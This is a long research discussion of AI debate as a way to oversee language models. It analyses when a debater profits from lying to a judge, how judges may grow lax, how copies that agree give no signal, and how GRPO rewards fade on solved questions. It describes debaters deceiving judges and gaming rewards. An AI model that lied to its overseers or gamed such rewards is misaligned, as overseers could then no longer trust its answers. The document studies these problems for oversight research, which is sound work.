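Game theorists would treat this as an inspection game, in which one player decides whether to cheat and the other decides whether to check. The payoffs here are illustrative. An unchecked lie earns the debater 1 more than the truth would, and a caught lie lowers the debater's payoff by 4. A check always exposes a lie but lowers the judge's payoff by 0.05, while a missed lie lowers it by 1.

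If the judge checks a share p of all claims, lying changes the debater's average reward by (1 − p) − 4p, or 1 − 5p. This is zero when the judge checks 20% of claims. If checks fall to 10%, each lie gains 0.5 on average, and if they rise to 30%, each lie loses 0.5. The judge's expected loss from skipping a check equals the share of claims that are lies. This matches its loss from checking when 5% of claims are lies, so at that rate the judge is indifferent between checking and skipping. In the game's only equilibrium, the judge checks 20% of claims and the debater lies in 5% of them.

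Out of 10,000 claims, 500 are then lies, and the judge catches 100. So even if the reply is right, some lies remain, just often enough to make checking worthwhile. A harsher penalty doesn't change that rate. If the penalty for a caught lie is 9, the judge has to check only 10% of claims to deter lying, but the debater still lies 5% of the time, and the judge catches 50 lies instead of 100. Halving the effort each check takes does halve the lies. This is one reason to want an opponent, since a critic who points to the false step makes a lie easier to check.

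Learning may also fail to settle at the equilibrium. Suppose the judge checks few claims and lies are rare. Lies increase until the judge checks more than 20% of claims, but by then they are well above 5%, so the judge keeps checking more. Lies then fall below 5%, the judge checks less, and the cycle starts again. Irving and colleagues describe one turn of such a cycle when they worry that honest agents might forget how to defend against dishonesty. The judge gets regular practice, but how good it is at the end depends on when training stops.

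### A trusted lie may earn no more than the truth

The inspection game assumes that an unchecked lie earns more than the truth. That is reasonable for tax evasion, where the cheat keeps money that an honest person would have paid. But a debater's reward is the probability the judge gives its claim. If the judge gives every claim 0.95, a lie earns the same as a true claim.

When the gain changes from 1 to 0, a lie loses 4p on average, so lying is never profitable and breaks even only if the judge never checks. The judge has no reason to check while fewer than 5% of claims are lies, so any rate of lying from 0 to 5% is an equilibrium as long as the judge checks nothing. The judge can therefore stop checking without making lies profitable, as the reply requires.

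Within this range, the reward doesn't push the debater towards or away from lies, so smaller influences can determine where it drifts. These may include chance differences between sampled verdicts and whatever else the model is learning at the time. Lies might gain a small advantage if the truth takes longer to work out and the training also penalises long answers.

If the debater drifts past 5%, the judge has a reason to check again, and lying starts to lose reward. So a weaker form of the reply still holds: training on questions with known answers keeps the drift within limits. Those limits might be acceptable on the training questions, but the judge is meant for questions that nobody can check, and it gets no such correction on them.

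### How should a trusting judge read a caught lie?

Even if a lie returns and an opponent exposes it, the judge may not know what to conclude. One critic of debate illustrated this with a judge who can add only two numbers at a time and has to decide the sum of a long list. The first debater says the sum is 92. The second says it is 91, because the first half comes to 50 and the second half to 41. If the first debater disputed one of those sums, the two could narrow their disagreement to a single addition, as Alice and Bob did with the count of primes.

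If the judge has learned that first speakers nearly always tell the truth, the first debater does best to avoid breaking down its argument or disputing specific points, because its opponent could attack each new statement. The judge gives little weight to the second debater's objections, since the second debater is usually defending a false answer after the first has taken the true one. The first debater wins because the judge trusts it, and the exchange that was supposed to expose errors never takes place.

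Catching the first debater in an outright falsehood may not help either. The judge has to decide whether the falsehood means the answer is wrong or is a slip that doesn't affect it. If first speakers never lie in equilibrium, the judge has no experience with their lies on which to base that decision.

Suppose, for illustration, that the first debater defends a false answer in one debate out of 1,000, and that its opponent catches it in a false statement in half of those. The probability that the answer is wrong when a debater is caught then depends on how often opponents catch debaters who are defending the true answer. If that happens in one debate out of 100, the probability is 5%. It rises to 33% at one in 1,000 and 98% at one in 100,000. A judge would need a very large number of debates to tell these cases apart. In the limit where debaters are never caught, whichever answer they defend,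 Bayes' rule divides zero by zero, and any probability is consistent with what the judge has seen.

A suspicious judge doesn't solve the problem, because she would see a list of partial sums she doesn't believe and a few additions she can check, which together don't give her the total. The critic also thought her suspicion would make training hard to start. Early on, debaters are bad at finding errors, so the lack of a refutation is little evidence that a partial sum is correct, and a debater gains nothing by giving partial sums.

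One of the inventors of AI debate replied that the judge should follow a rule. In an early version of the rule, debaters who disagree about part of an argument spend the remaining rounds on that part, and whoever wins it wins the debate. The judge assumes that the speaker could have defended any unchallenged statement in the remaining rounds. A debater that neither justifies its own answer nor challenges its opponent's justification therefore loses to one that gives reasons.

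The rule sets a fixed penalty for a caught falsehood, however rare such falsehoods are, so the judge doesn't have to estimate what one implies. But it assumes that debaters can defend what they leave unchallenged, and the reply accepted that this is untrue early in training. How much a judge may infer from an unchallenged statement was still an open question. A trained judge might also unlearn the rule. If it learns only to predict correct answers, and the first speaker is nearly always right, ignoring the rule barely hurts its predictions.

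### A judge that adopts the claim and still punishes lies

An image experiment from 2026 comes closest to testing the reply directly, and its results are more encouraging than the last few paragraphs might suggest. It builds on the 2018 game in which players reveal pixels to a judge, but here the judge keeps learning from the game's plays. The judge, a small neural network, saw only four of each image's 36 cells and had to say which of ten classes the image belonged to. The images came from three datasets: handwritten digits (MNIST), pictures of clothing (FashionMNIST) and small colour photographs (CIFAR-10). The experimenters also made a "whitened" version of each dataset, removing the simplest statistical differences between classes so that a classifier has to recognise more complex patterns.

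In the consultancy version, one agent sees the whole image, names a class and chooses all four cells. It picks whichever combination of class and cells the judge will score highest, whether or not the class is correct. In the debate versions, the first agent names a class and a second agent chooses half the cells. Under the simplest scoring rule, the second agent picks cells to lower the judge's score for the first agent's class. The experimenters also tried rules under which the second agent names a class of its own, including one that let both agents commit to the same class from the start.

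At each training step, the agents search for their best play against the current judge. The judge then adjusts its weights to better predict the image's true class from that play. Every protocol searches 1,296 ways of revealing cells per image, so that none gets more search than another.

Some judges saw only the cells, as in 2018, while others also saw the class the first agent named. The table gives the accuracy of both kinds of judge in debates under the simplest rule. In the "shuffled" rows, the judge trained on debates that didn't show which agent had revealed which cell.

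| Protocol | MNIST, claim hidden | MNIST, claim shown | Whitened FashionMNIST, claim shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 95.79% | 94.42% | 75.46% |
| Debate, two cells each in one turn | 92.30% | 93.34% | 75.26% |
| The same, shuffled | 86.98% | 94.07% | 75.87% |
| Debate, one cell at a time | 85.19% | 88.91% | 65.47% |
| The same, shuffled | 73.67% | 87.90% | 67.85% |

When the judge could see the claim, its accuracy almost exactly matched that of the claims. In consultancy on MNIST, both were 94.42%. The experimenters concluded that the judge essentially learned to adopt whatever class the first agent named. It also no longer mattered much which agent had revealed which cell. This looks like the lax judge Roger warned about, but the claims were still true far more often than the 10% expected from naming classes at random.

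The explanation is that the judge accepted the claims it saw but would have given many other claims a lower score. Suppose the judge began to score the claim "this is a 9" more highly when the image was a 4. Once that claim scored higher than the true one, the agent would make it. The judge would then see the false claim together with the true class, and training would lower its score for claims of that kind. Lying would stop raising the agent's score almost at once. The judge can therefore agree with nearly every claim it sees and still give the agent a reason to be honest, which is how the reply is supposed to work.

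The judge didn't catch every lie. In consultancy, about 5.6% of the claims were false on MNIST and about 24.5% on whitened FashionMNIST, where a network that saw the whole image was right 97% of the time. In these cases, the agent had found a false class that scored higher than the true one. The experimenters point out that this outcome is stable. Once the judge is as good as four cells and a small network allow, it can't learn anything more from the lies that still get past it.

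A comparison with a frozen judge, trained only on randomly chosen cells, suggests that relearning matters. With this judge, more search made the consultant less honest. When the consultant searched all 58,905 ways of choosing four cells, it named the true class on 50.62% of the whitened FashionMNIST images. When it had to rely on random cells, and so named the class with the best average score, it was right on 72.50%.

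With a trained judge, more search had the opposite effect. In separate runs on the same images, increasing the consultant's search from 324 sets of cells to 1,296 raised the accuracy of its claims from 73.57% to 76.58%. On CIFAR-10, increasing the search from 144 sets to 1,296 raised accuracy from 44.94% to 46.98%. The consultant also finds more informative cells when it searches more, which may account for part of the gain.

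Training the judge didn't always work. In another version, the judge had to predict only whether the first agent's claim was correct, not which of the ten classes was correct. With ten of the thirteen judges trained this way, the accuracy of the claims ended between 9.8% and 10.3%, and the best of the other three reached 20.4%. Meanwhile, the judges' prediction errors fell steadily. The experimenters attribute the failure to the training target and recommend training the judge to give a probability for every possible answer.

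The kind of tie described earlier could produce this collapse. If the judge gives every claim a 10% chance of being correct, all claims earn the same reward, so the agent has no reason to prefer the true one and about 10% of its claims are true. The judge's prediction is then accurate, so training gives the judge no reason to change it. This matters for debate between language models because a judge that predicts whether a consultant's answer is correct has the same kind of target. But those judges usually choose between two answers and start with some ability to read arguments, so they may be less likely to collapse.

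### Lies the debater never tries

The agents in the image experiment have an advantage over language models because they never have to learn that lying is rewarded. They have no weights of their own and carry no learned behavior from one step to the next. For each image, the consultant scores all ten classes on up to 1,296 sets of cells, so it compares the truth with nine lies every time. It immediately finds any weakness in the judge that this search can reach. The experimenters note that only the judge is learning, so no second learner can set off cycles, and they had no trouble with unstable training.

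A language model learns only from the answers it writes. If it has become honest, it may write no lies for long periods, and training can't reward lying during that time even if the judge would now accept a lie. If the debater lies in one attempt out of 10,000 and a training step uses 4,000 attempts, each step has about a 33% chance of containing a lie. But the judge may have become lax about only one kind of lie, such as fabricated quotations. If 1% of the debater's lies are of that kind, they occur in one attempt out of a million, and the first will take about 250 steps to appear on average. The lie also has to be good enough to win, and a single success among 4,000 attempts may not change the model much.

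A debater that doesn't try lies is honest, as its designers want, but its honesty then depends on habit rather than on a judge that would catch it lying. A different kind of question, a new prompt or a more capable model could change that habit. The debater would then start lying when the judge is least prepared for it, and if training has already ended, the judge won't relearn to detect lies.

Designers can reduce this risk by instructing a copy of the model to lie and checking whether the judge accepts the result. If the judge does, the designers learn that lying is rewarded before the debater finds out for itself. Alice had plenty of wrong answers to learn from because the DeepMind researchers instructed her to give them, but a debater that is already honest has no lies to compare with its true answers.

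Reinforcement learning can also miss a rewarding strategy for more ordinary reasons. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) tested prover-estimator debate, a protocol that Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras proposed in 2025. One model, the prover, breaks a claim into smaller claims. Another, the estimator, gives the probability that each is true. The prover then picks the smaller claim whose probability it rates least accurate, and the process repeats until the claims are simple enough to check. In theory, an honest prover earns a positive reward on average and a dishonest one a negative reward if the estimator's probabilities are accurate and the breakdowns meet certain conditions.

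Guan and Hou trained an estimator and a prover on multiple-choice questions about long passages, starting each from its own copy of a language model with 1 billion parameters. Stronger commercial models checked the final claims. The estimator learned from its errors after every round of debates, and the prover learned by reinforcement after every fifth round. Neither improved reliably. The estimator's accuracy stayed near 0.6, and the prover's average reward was mostly negative. The prover also barely changed from its starting model, so an untrained prover would probably have done about as well. Runs with models of 3 billion and 8 billion parameters also showed no clear learning.

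Guan and Hou call this an "incentive–optimization mismatch", meaning that a game can reward honesty in equilibrium without giving learners a usable path to that equilibrium. They consider the failure structural and not just a matter of scale, but their experiment can't establish that. Training lasted at most 100 rounds for the smallest model, so its prover had no more than 20 updates. The smaller claims it wrote often had little to do with the original one, the checks were noisy, and the debates were short. The paper lists most of these limitations. Because the prover changed so little, the experiment hardly tested what behavior the incentives would eventually produce, but it does show that incentives that are correct in theory aren't enough to make a model learn.

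Guan and Hou suggest that future attempts train the estimator alone until its probabilities are accurate, then freeze it while the prover learns. After that, both would learn together, with many estimator updates for each prover update. In inspection-game terms, the judge would start out able to catch lies and would adjust faster than the debater.

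## What happens when both debaters choose the same answer?

When both debaters give the same answer, even a judge who is good at catching lies has little to do. Neither debater gains by pointing out a flaw in the answer they share, and the model can't learn which answer to give from a verdict for one over the other. The problem doesn't arise in open debate, where the second debater has to object to the first's answer, as Bob did in the runs by Kenton and colleagues.

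### How often would two copies disagree?

Suppose two debaters each answer a yes/no question correctly with probability a, and their errors are independent. The first is right and the second wrong with probability a(1 − a), and the reverse is equally likely, so they disagree with probability 2a(1 − a). As the debaters improve, this probability falls from 50% when they are guessing to 18% when they are right 90% of the time and about 2% when they are right 99% of the time. Over 10,000 questions, the number on which they argue opposite sides falls from 5,000 to about 200.

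Copies of one model share many errors, which lowers these figures further. If the errors have correlation r, the disagreement rate is 2a(1 − a)(1 − r). The table compares independent errors with errors that have a correlation of 0.77. This is the figure given earlier for different models' forecasting errors, and it is again only an illustration.

| Accuracy | Disagreement, independent errors | Disagreement, correlation 0.77 | Agreed answers that are wrong, independent errors | Agreed answers that are wrong, correlation 0.77 |
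|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 11.5% | 50% | 50% |
| 90% | 18% | 4.1% | 1.2% | 8.3% |
| 99% | 2.0% | 0.5% | 0.01% | 0.8% |

If two debaters are usually right and their errors are independent, rare disagreement means they are nearly always right. But correlated errors can also make disagreement rare, because the debaters make the same mistakes. Someone who observed 11.5% disagreement and assumed independence would estimate the debaters' accuracy at 94%, when they might be right only half the time.

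The formula also uses an average over questions. A model that always gives the same answer to the same question will never disagree with its copy, whether it is right on 99% of questions or 50%. Open-ended questions leave more room for disagreement because two wrong answers can differ, but the judge then hears a debate between two false answers.

### Agreement before the answer is right

A participant in an online discussion of debate suggested calling agreement a draw, expecting a poor training signal but perhaps a better equilibrium. Suppose a draw earns both debaters 0, the winner of a disagreement earns 1, the loser earns −1, and the judge always prefers the truth. Giving the true answer instead of the false one then earns a debater 0 rather than −1 if the other copy gives the true answer, and 1 rather than 0 if the other copy gives the false one. Honesty is therefore the best strategy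 whatever the other copy does, even if every debate between honest copies ends in a draw.

Another participant defended a similar rule, which rewards each debater with the judge's probability for its answer minus the probability for its opponent's. Rewards range from −1 to 1, and a shared answer earns 0. The participant saw no reason why a learning algorithm should settle at 0 instead of searching for a higher reward. But they accepted that debaters who share an answer have no incentive to find flaws in each other's arguments, and so may learn less from the debate.

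A model can't learn from an answer it doesn't try. If it gives the true answer to some question once in 1,000 attempts, two copies will disagree in about 0.2% of their debates on that question. The rate is the same if it gives the true answer 999 times in 1,000. So once the model has settled on an answer, even a false one, the reward can do little to correct it.

The critic of debate who used the example of summing a long list worried that two copies of a network might give the same answer from early in training, simply because they are the same network, long before that answer is any good. Adding random noise to each copy might not keep their answers different, because the noise carries no useful information and training could teach the network to ignore it. Even if one copy found the true answer, it might not yet be able to defend it. It would then lose the debate, and training would push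 it back towards the usual answer.

The critic also didn't see an easy way to make the debaters choose different answers. If the second debater has to choose a different answer after seeing the first, the judge learns that second answers are usually false. If a rule instead treats both debaters the same and pushes them away from the answers they would naturally give, it pushes them away from the best answer, so both are probably defending something false.

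### Sampling until the answers differ

A defender of debate proposed discarding the rounds in which the debaters agree. The experimenter, or a model standing in, would check whether the two answers match. If they do, the debaters would try again or move on to another question. This would be very inefficient if nearly all the answers matched, but the defender added that training would probably be finished by then anyway.

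The critic objected that moving on to another question leaves the model with no training signal wherever the copies agree. This matters because the copies may agree because they share weights, rather than because they found a good answer. Sampling again on the same question is better, though it can be slow. A model that gives one answer 90% of the time needs about 6 pairs on average to produce a disagreement. At 99% it needs about 50, and at 99.9% about 500. On open-ended questions, most unusual answers will be much worse than the usual one, so many of the debates would teach the model only to avoid unusual answers.

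*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used a filter of this kind in an experiment without debate training, keeping only questions on which two models initially gave different answers and at least one was right. The models then looked for their key point of disagreement, and after each exchange they could keep their answer or adopt the other's. Judges weaker than the models were 62.1% accurate, compared with 49.2% when the models had to defend their initial answers throughout.

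This suggests that agreement can help a judge if the models reach it by examining each other's reasons, which is different from two copies agreeing before either has said anything. But Jiang and colleagues assume that the models generally follow the instruction to seek the truth, whereas debate training is meant to work without that assumption. They also needed an answer key to know that at least one answer was right, so on a question nobody can check, their filter can only confirm that the answers differ.

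The researchers call it an "agreement trap" when both models end up with the wrong answer. Their theoretical analysis assumes that the judge nearly always accepts an answer the models share, so these cases nearly always count as failures. A filter applied before the discussion can't prevent both models from ending up with the wrong answer later, and it hides the questions that both got wrong from the start.

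The defender's second suggestion was importance sampling, which avoids the wait for a disagreement. The experimenter picks two different answers and scales the effect of the debate by how likely the model was to produce such a pair. If the model gives the true answer 99% of the time, two samples differ about 2% of the time, so a staged debate counts about a fiftieth as much as an ordinary one. Training takes less compute and is less noisy, but the average push towards the truth is as small as before. Leaving out the scaling would make the push larger, but the model would then train on a different mix of debates from the one it would produce itself.

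The scaling requires knowing how likely the model was to give each answer. That is simple for "yes" and "no". It is harder for a free-form answer, because one can compute the probability of a particular text, but the model could express the same answer in very many ways.

### Paying the model to vary its answers

The defender thought of early agreement as an ordinary exploration problem, in which the learner settles on one choice before trying the others enough. A standard remedy is an entropy bonus, an extra reward for spreading probability over several answers. The experimenter starts with a large bonus and reduces it to zero during training.

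Under the draw rule above, the true answer is worth 1 more than the false one. If the bonus is β times the entropy of the model's answers, measured with natural logarithms, a model that maximises its total reward will have log-odds of 1/β in favour of the truth. When β is 0.5, it gives the true answer 88% of the time, and two copies disagree in 21% of debates. When β is 0.25, it gives the true answer 98% of the time, and two copies disagree in 3.5% of debates. When β is 0.1, they disagree in about one debate out of 10,000.

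The bonus therefore creates disagreement by rewarding the model for sometimes giving false answers, so the experimenter has to remove it by the end of training. Early in training it could be very useful, since it keeps the debaters giving the true answer some of the time until they learn to defend it. The critic accepted that some version of these suggestions would probably work. I think the critic is right about the early problem, at least on questions with a short list of possible answers. On open-ended questions, a model might earn much of the bonus by rewording the same answer.

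But the bonus only delays the loss of opposition late in training, because copies that know the answer will agree again once it fades. If the debates were only meant to find the right answers to the training questions, the defender can reasonably say that training is done. But if they were also keeping the judge alert, or keeping the debaters practised at refuting lies, that practice stops while the model may still have to answer harder questions.

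### Disguising or separating the two sides

In another arrangement the critic proposed, the second debater must still choose a different answer, but the judge isn't told who chose first. The judge would then hear two opposing cases without knowing which was more likely to be true, and couldn't simply side with the debater who chose freely, as open debate otherwise allows.

The weakness is that the debaters may reveal which of them chose first. One could argue that its opponent's answer looks chosen to be close to an answer already given. If the debaters can examine each other's internal activations, one might prove that its opponent had seen its answer before choosing. Designers could forbid such examination, but they might want to allow it because it helps expose deception.

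The participant who defended the difference rule suggested dealing with this by splitting the work between four models. Two models give answers, and the other two debate them. A coin toss assigns the answerers' roles. The first answerer gets a higher reward when the judge believes its answer, and the second gets a higher reward when the judge disbelieves the first's answer. Only the answerers see the result of the toss, so the debaters can't tell the judge which answer came from which role. This is no longer fully open debate, though, because the second answerer has a reason to offer a plausible falsehood.

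Both schemes still need a way to decide whether two answers really differ. Someone asking how to irrigate a region might get one answer about pumps and channels and another about water prices, and both could be right. "9,991 is not prime" and "9,991 is divisible by 97" are different sentences that support the same answer. A debater that must differ from its opponent could exploit either case by giving an answer that looks different but doesn't conflict with its opponent's.

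A more radical proposal is to have the debaters defend unrelated claims. One debater defends claim A and attacks the other's case for claim B, the other does the reverse, and the judge decides who did better overall. The debaters then can't choose the same answer, and nobody has to decide whether their answers conflict. The critic thought this solved the problem completely. The defender of debate agreed that the safety argument didn't depend on both sides answering the same question, but thought that answers to one question would be easier to compare.

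The scheme also makes the trained model awkward to use, because the model has learned to defend claims instead of answering questions. To get round this, the proposal's inventor suggested asking the model to defend a claim about its own defence, such as "To build a rocket, I will follow the first suggestion you make here." If an experimenter picks the claims, some will be false and a debater will have to defend them, as happens with assigned sides.

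The participant who proposed the four-model scheme originally assumed that debates would be about yes/no questions with assigned positions. The critic agreed that this would largely remove the problem, but had also heard the objection that yes/no questions are rarely as simple as they look. The best answer may be "it depends", or that the question rests on a mistake, and debaters assigned "yes" and "no" may spend their time arguing about what the question means.

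### When two agents named the same class

The 2026 image experiment, in which a judge sees four cells of an image, included a test of fully open debate. Under its *symmetric* rule, the first agent names a class, the second hears it and names a class too, and then they reveal the cells. The first agent's reward is the judge's score for its class minus the score for the second agent's class, and the second agent tries to make this difference as small as possible.

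Suppose the judge would end up giving 0.7 to "this is a 4" and at most 0.2 to any other digit. If the second agent names 9, it loses by at least 0.5. If it also names 4, it ties, because both agents get the same score whichever cells the judge sees. Neither agent then has any reason to reveal a useful cell.

In the experiments, the agents often chose the same answer. The table gives results on MNIST for three rules. Under the critic rule, the second agent names no class and only tries to lower the first agent's score. Under the commit-last rule, the second agent names a class once all the cells are visible.

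| Rule and order of play | Judge's accuracy, claims hidden | First agent's accuracy, claims hidden | Judge's accuracy, claims shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critic, two cells each in one turn | 92.30% | 92.60% | 93.34% |
| Critic, one cell at a time | 85.19% | 86.81% | 88.91% |
| Symmetric, two cells each in one turn | 58.41% | 93.80% | 94.02% |
| Symmetric, one cell at a time | 58.55% | 88.62% | 88.29% |
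| Commit-last, two cells each in one turn | 87.83% | 88.08% | 94.07% |
| Commit-last, one cell at a time | 81.35% | 84.61% | 88.78% |

When the judge couldn't see the claims, it was about 58% accurate under the symmetric rule, slightly below the 60.6% for a judge trained on randomly chosen cells. The first agent still named the right class in 88% to 94% of cases, so the failure did no visible harm here if designers keep only the first answer after training, as they plan to.

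One explanation is that an opponent can have an effect without disagreeing. The first agent searched ahead, so it could predict that the second agent would respond to a weak claim by naming a stronger rival class. This gave it a reason to name the right class even if the second agent then agreed. As with lying, this works because the agents compare all ten classes on every image, using a sample of the possible cells. A language model that had never encountered a disagreeing copy of itself would have no comparable way to predict a challenge.

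The images may also have been too easy to show the damage. When the experimenters averaged a frozen judge's scores over every possible set of four cells, the highest-scoring class was right for 93.53% of MNIST images. An agent that names the class this kind of judge favours on average will usually be right, even if the cells it reveals are useless. The experimenters warn that this probably won't hold elsewhere, since random lines from a book, for example, rarely answer a specific question about it.

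The proposed remedy is the commit-last rule, under which the second agent names its class only after the judge has seen the evidence. The second agent can still name the same class as the first. If the first agent's class scores highest on the revealed cells, the second agent does best to agree, and the score difference is zero. If another class scores higher, the second agent names that one and wins. The first agent therefore has to reveal cells that support its claim, and the second has a reason to look for cells that undermine it.

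This restored most of the judge's accuracy when the claims were hidden, although the simple critic rule did better. When the judge could see the claims, the three rules gave nearly the same results, and none clearly beat consultancy. So the experiment shows that committing last removes this failure, but not that it leads to better answers. The experimenters recommend trying it in debates between language models, where the second debater would criticise the first answer before saying whether it agreed. They prefer this to requiring the debaters to give different answers, because they see no reliable way to measure whether two realistic answers differ.

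### Penalising agreement on a wrong answer

Another approach is to let debaters agree but penalize them for agreeing on a false answer. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) let the critic agree with the proposer, so both can win or both can lose. They haven't trained debaters this way yet, but Elasky and Nakasako have described the rewards they would use. If the debaters disagree, one gains and the other loses. If they agree, both lose if they are wrong, and neither earns anything if they are right.

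Suppose each gain or loss is 1 and the judge is always right. If the critic assigns probability q to the solution being correct, its expected reward is 1 − 2q for disagreeing and −(1 − q) for agreeing, so it should disagree whenever q is below two-thirds. Without the penalty for shared errors, agreeing would always earn 0, and the critic should disagree only when q is below one-half. The penalty therefore gives the critic an incentive to challenge solutions it rates as slightly more likely right than wrong. The two rewards also never add up to more than zero, so a pair of copies can't gain by arranging to agree.

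A drawback of the rule is that the proposer earns 0 for a correct solution that the critic accepts and 1 for a correct solution that the critic wrongly disputes. The proposer might learn to write correct solutions that look wrong to the critic. The critic would lose reward each time it was fooled, so it should learn to be more careful, but the rule doesn't reward the proposer for being clear.

The penalty also requires someone to know that both debaters are wrong. This is easy if the question has a known answer, but then the experimenter could reward the proposer directly for being right. Without a known answer, the judge has to reject a solution that two stronger models endorse, without hearing any objection to it. Agreement on a wrong solution could be common, since Elasky and colleagues found that their critics' errors were mostly endorsements of wrong solutions.

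If the judge spots only a quarter of the wrong agreements and never penalises a right one, the critic should disagree when q is below about 0.56, so the penalty loses most of its effect. If the judge can't tell right agreements from wrong ones and penalises a quarter of all agreements at random, the threshold is about 0.63. The critic then challenges more solutions, but only because agreeing lowers its expected reward, and the penalty provides no information about which agreements were wrong.

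Designers could instead pay experts to check a small random sample of the agreed answers. If they check 1% and make the penalty 100 times larger, the expected penalty for agreeing on a wrong answer is the same as if they checked everything. But a model would rarely receive these penalties, so it would need many more debates to learn from them. Sampling also helps only on questions that experts can answer with enough time.

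## What can reward teach on questions the debater already gets right?

A debater can stop learning from a question it gets right on every attempt, even if an opponent always objects, because all its attempts may earn the same reward. This part of the argument against free choice follows from how current training methods turn rewards into weight updates, so it doesn't depend on having a trained judge or two debaters who both choose.

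### From rewards to advantages

Language models usually learn from rewards through policy-gradient training. The model writes several attempts at a question, each attempt gets a reward, and the algorithm makes the better attempts more likely and the worse ones less likely. In group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a widely used version, an attempt's advantage is its reward minus the average reward for the group of attempts at the same question. GRPO then divides this advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, a measure of how much they differ.

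Suppose a debater makes eight attempts, earning 1 for each win and 0 for each loss. If it wins six, the average reward is 0.75, so each win has an advantage of 0.25 and each loss has −0.75 before GRPO divides by the standard deviation. If it wins all eight, the average is 1, and both the differences from the average and the standard deviation are 0. GRPO's formula is then undefined, and *SCOPE-RL* (2026) follows the usual practice of setting the advantages to 0. The same happens if the debater loses all eight.

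Giving all eight good attempts the same positive advantage, instead of ignoring them, wouldn't help much. The probabilities of everything the model could write add up to 1, so training can't make all of it more likely. Over many samples the updates cancel out, and any single update favours whichever wordings the model happened to produce.

If each attempt wins with probability w, the variance of the reward is w(1 − w). *Goldilocks RL* (2026) gives the probability that all attempts in a group earn the same reward, which is w⁸ + (1 − w)⁸ for eight attempts.

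| Probability of winning | Reward variance | Standard deviation | Probability that eight attempts score alike |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.8% |
| 0.75 | 0.1875 | 0.43 | 10% |
| 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.30 | 43% |
| 0.95 | 0.0475 | 0.22 | 66% |
| 0.99 | 0.0099 | 0.10 | 92% |

GRPO gets no signal from a group of attempts that all win, so a debater that wins 99% of the time can make eight attempts at each of 100 questions and learn from only about eight of them. When a group contains a single loss, dividing by the group's standard deviation gives that loss a lot of weight. With four wins and four losses, each win gets an advantage of 1 and each loss gets −1. With seven wins and one loss, each win gets 0.38 and the loss gets −2.65.

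This makes up for only part of the shortage. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) shows that GRPO's average update is proportional to the standard deviation of the rewards. If winning and losing attempts differ as much at w = 0.99 as at w = 0.5, the update is about a fifth as large at 0.99. Without dividing by the standard deviation, the update is proportional to the variance and is about a twenty-fifth as large.

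The weights may still move when the advantages are zero, because many training runs penalise drift from the starting model. In *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026), this penalty dominated the updates on 190 mathematics questions that a model had got right in all of 512 attempts or in none. A solved question could therefore pull a debater back towards its earlier behaviour. If the debater started losing as a result, its groups would contain losses again and the reward would push it back towards winning.

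### Training on checkable answers has the same problem

The same is true outside debate, such as when a model trains on mathematics problems with an answer key. *DAPO* (2025), a paper from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, found that the share of problems the model solved on every attempt kept rising during training, which left fewer useful problems in each batch. Its remedy, dynamic sampling, discards every problem on which all 16 attempts are right or all are wrong, and draws more problems until the batch is full. The model's score on a 2024 mathematics competition rose from 42 to 50 when the researchers added dynamic sampling as the last of five changes to GRPO.

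Finding useful problems takes more attempts as the model improves. *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025) calculates how many attempts a model needs, on average, to produce at least one success and one failure on the same problem. It needs about 10 if it is right 90% of the time, and the same formula gives about 100 at 99%. The paper also points out that reported training steps usually leave out the discarded attempts, which can make dynamic sampling look more efficient than it is. Some later methods, including *Goldilocks RL* and *LEEPS* (2026), try to avoid this waste by choosing problems before the model attempts them. *Goldilocks RL* trains a second model to predict how much the rewards on a problem will vary.

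Designers of debate training could likewise move on to harder questions. If the goal is finding right answers, losing the signal on solved questions then mostly wastes computing time, which is a weak reason to restrict the debater's choice of side. The debater does lose practice at arguing, as it does when designers discard debates in which two copies of it agree.

### Getting failures out of solved questions

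Another approach is to make the model fail on questions it normally solves. Kim, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning*, gave a small model 128 attempts at each of 7,500 mathematics problems. For 2,147 of the problems, between 121 and 127 of the attempts were correct. Ordinary training on those 2,147 problems raised the model's average score on five test sets from 40.6% to 40.7%.

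The researchers then took one wrong attempt at each problem, cut it off partway, and had the model continue from there. They chose the cut so that the model would recover about half the time, which gives the largest variance in reward. Training on these partial wrong attempts raised the average to 44.5%, slightly more than the 44.0% the model reached by training on the same number of new medium-difficulty problems. The model also got better at recovering from other wrong starts, though it made less use of correct ones. The experiment covered only mathematics and one model with 1.5 billion parameters.

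A debater could train this way without anyone assigning it a false answer. It would start from an opening in which it had begun to argue for the wrong side, and could still switch sides. The designers would need to recognise such openings, which is easy with an answer key but not with a fallible judge.

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Save Your Saturated Data*, came closer to assigning the false side. They kept only problems that a model had solved on all eight attempts, then told the model to write wrong solutions and used these to replace two of the eight attempts in each group. The table gives average scores on eight test sets for two models.

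| Training on solved problems | 1.7 billion parameters | 4 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.2 | 35.8 |
| Ordinary GRPO | 28.9 | 38.7 |
| More random sampling | 29.7 | 38.1 |
| Three imaginary attempts with zero reward | 30.7 | 35.9 |
| Right solutions with the final answer replaced | 27.7 | 33.4 |
| Wrong solutions written by the model | 31.5 | 41.2 |

Ordinary GRPO helped the larger model more than one might expect if the problems gave no signal. One likely reason is that a model can get a problem right eight times in a row and still sometimes fail it. A model that is right 90% of the time gets all eight attempts right 43% of the time, so some groups would have contained failures during training.

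The imaginary attempts lower the group's average, so every real attempt gets the same positive advantage. This was unreliable, as expected from the cancelling described earlier. Replacing only the final answer with a wrong one creates real differences in reward, but it also penalises the correct reasoning that led up to it. Wrong solutions helped both models when the reasoning was wrong as well as the answer.

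Using deliberately wrong solutions only partly resembles assigning sides, because those solutions always earned zero, which gave the model something to move away from. A debater assigned a false answer earns more the better it misleads the judge, so training can teach it to lie better. Yang and colleagues therefore offer some support for including false arguments in training, but not for rewarding the model when those arguments succeed.

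### Choosing, arguing and attacking

A debater's reward could teach it which answer to choose, how to argue for that answer, and how to attack a false one. On a question it already gets right, the debater has nothing more to learn about which answer to choose. It may still have a lot to learn about arguing, if the judge gives graded scores instead of just naming a winner.

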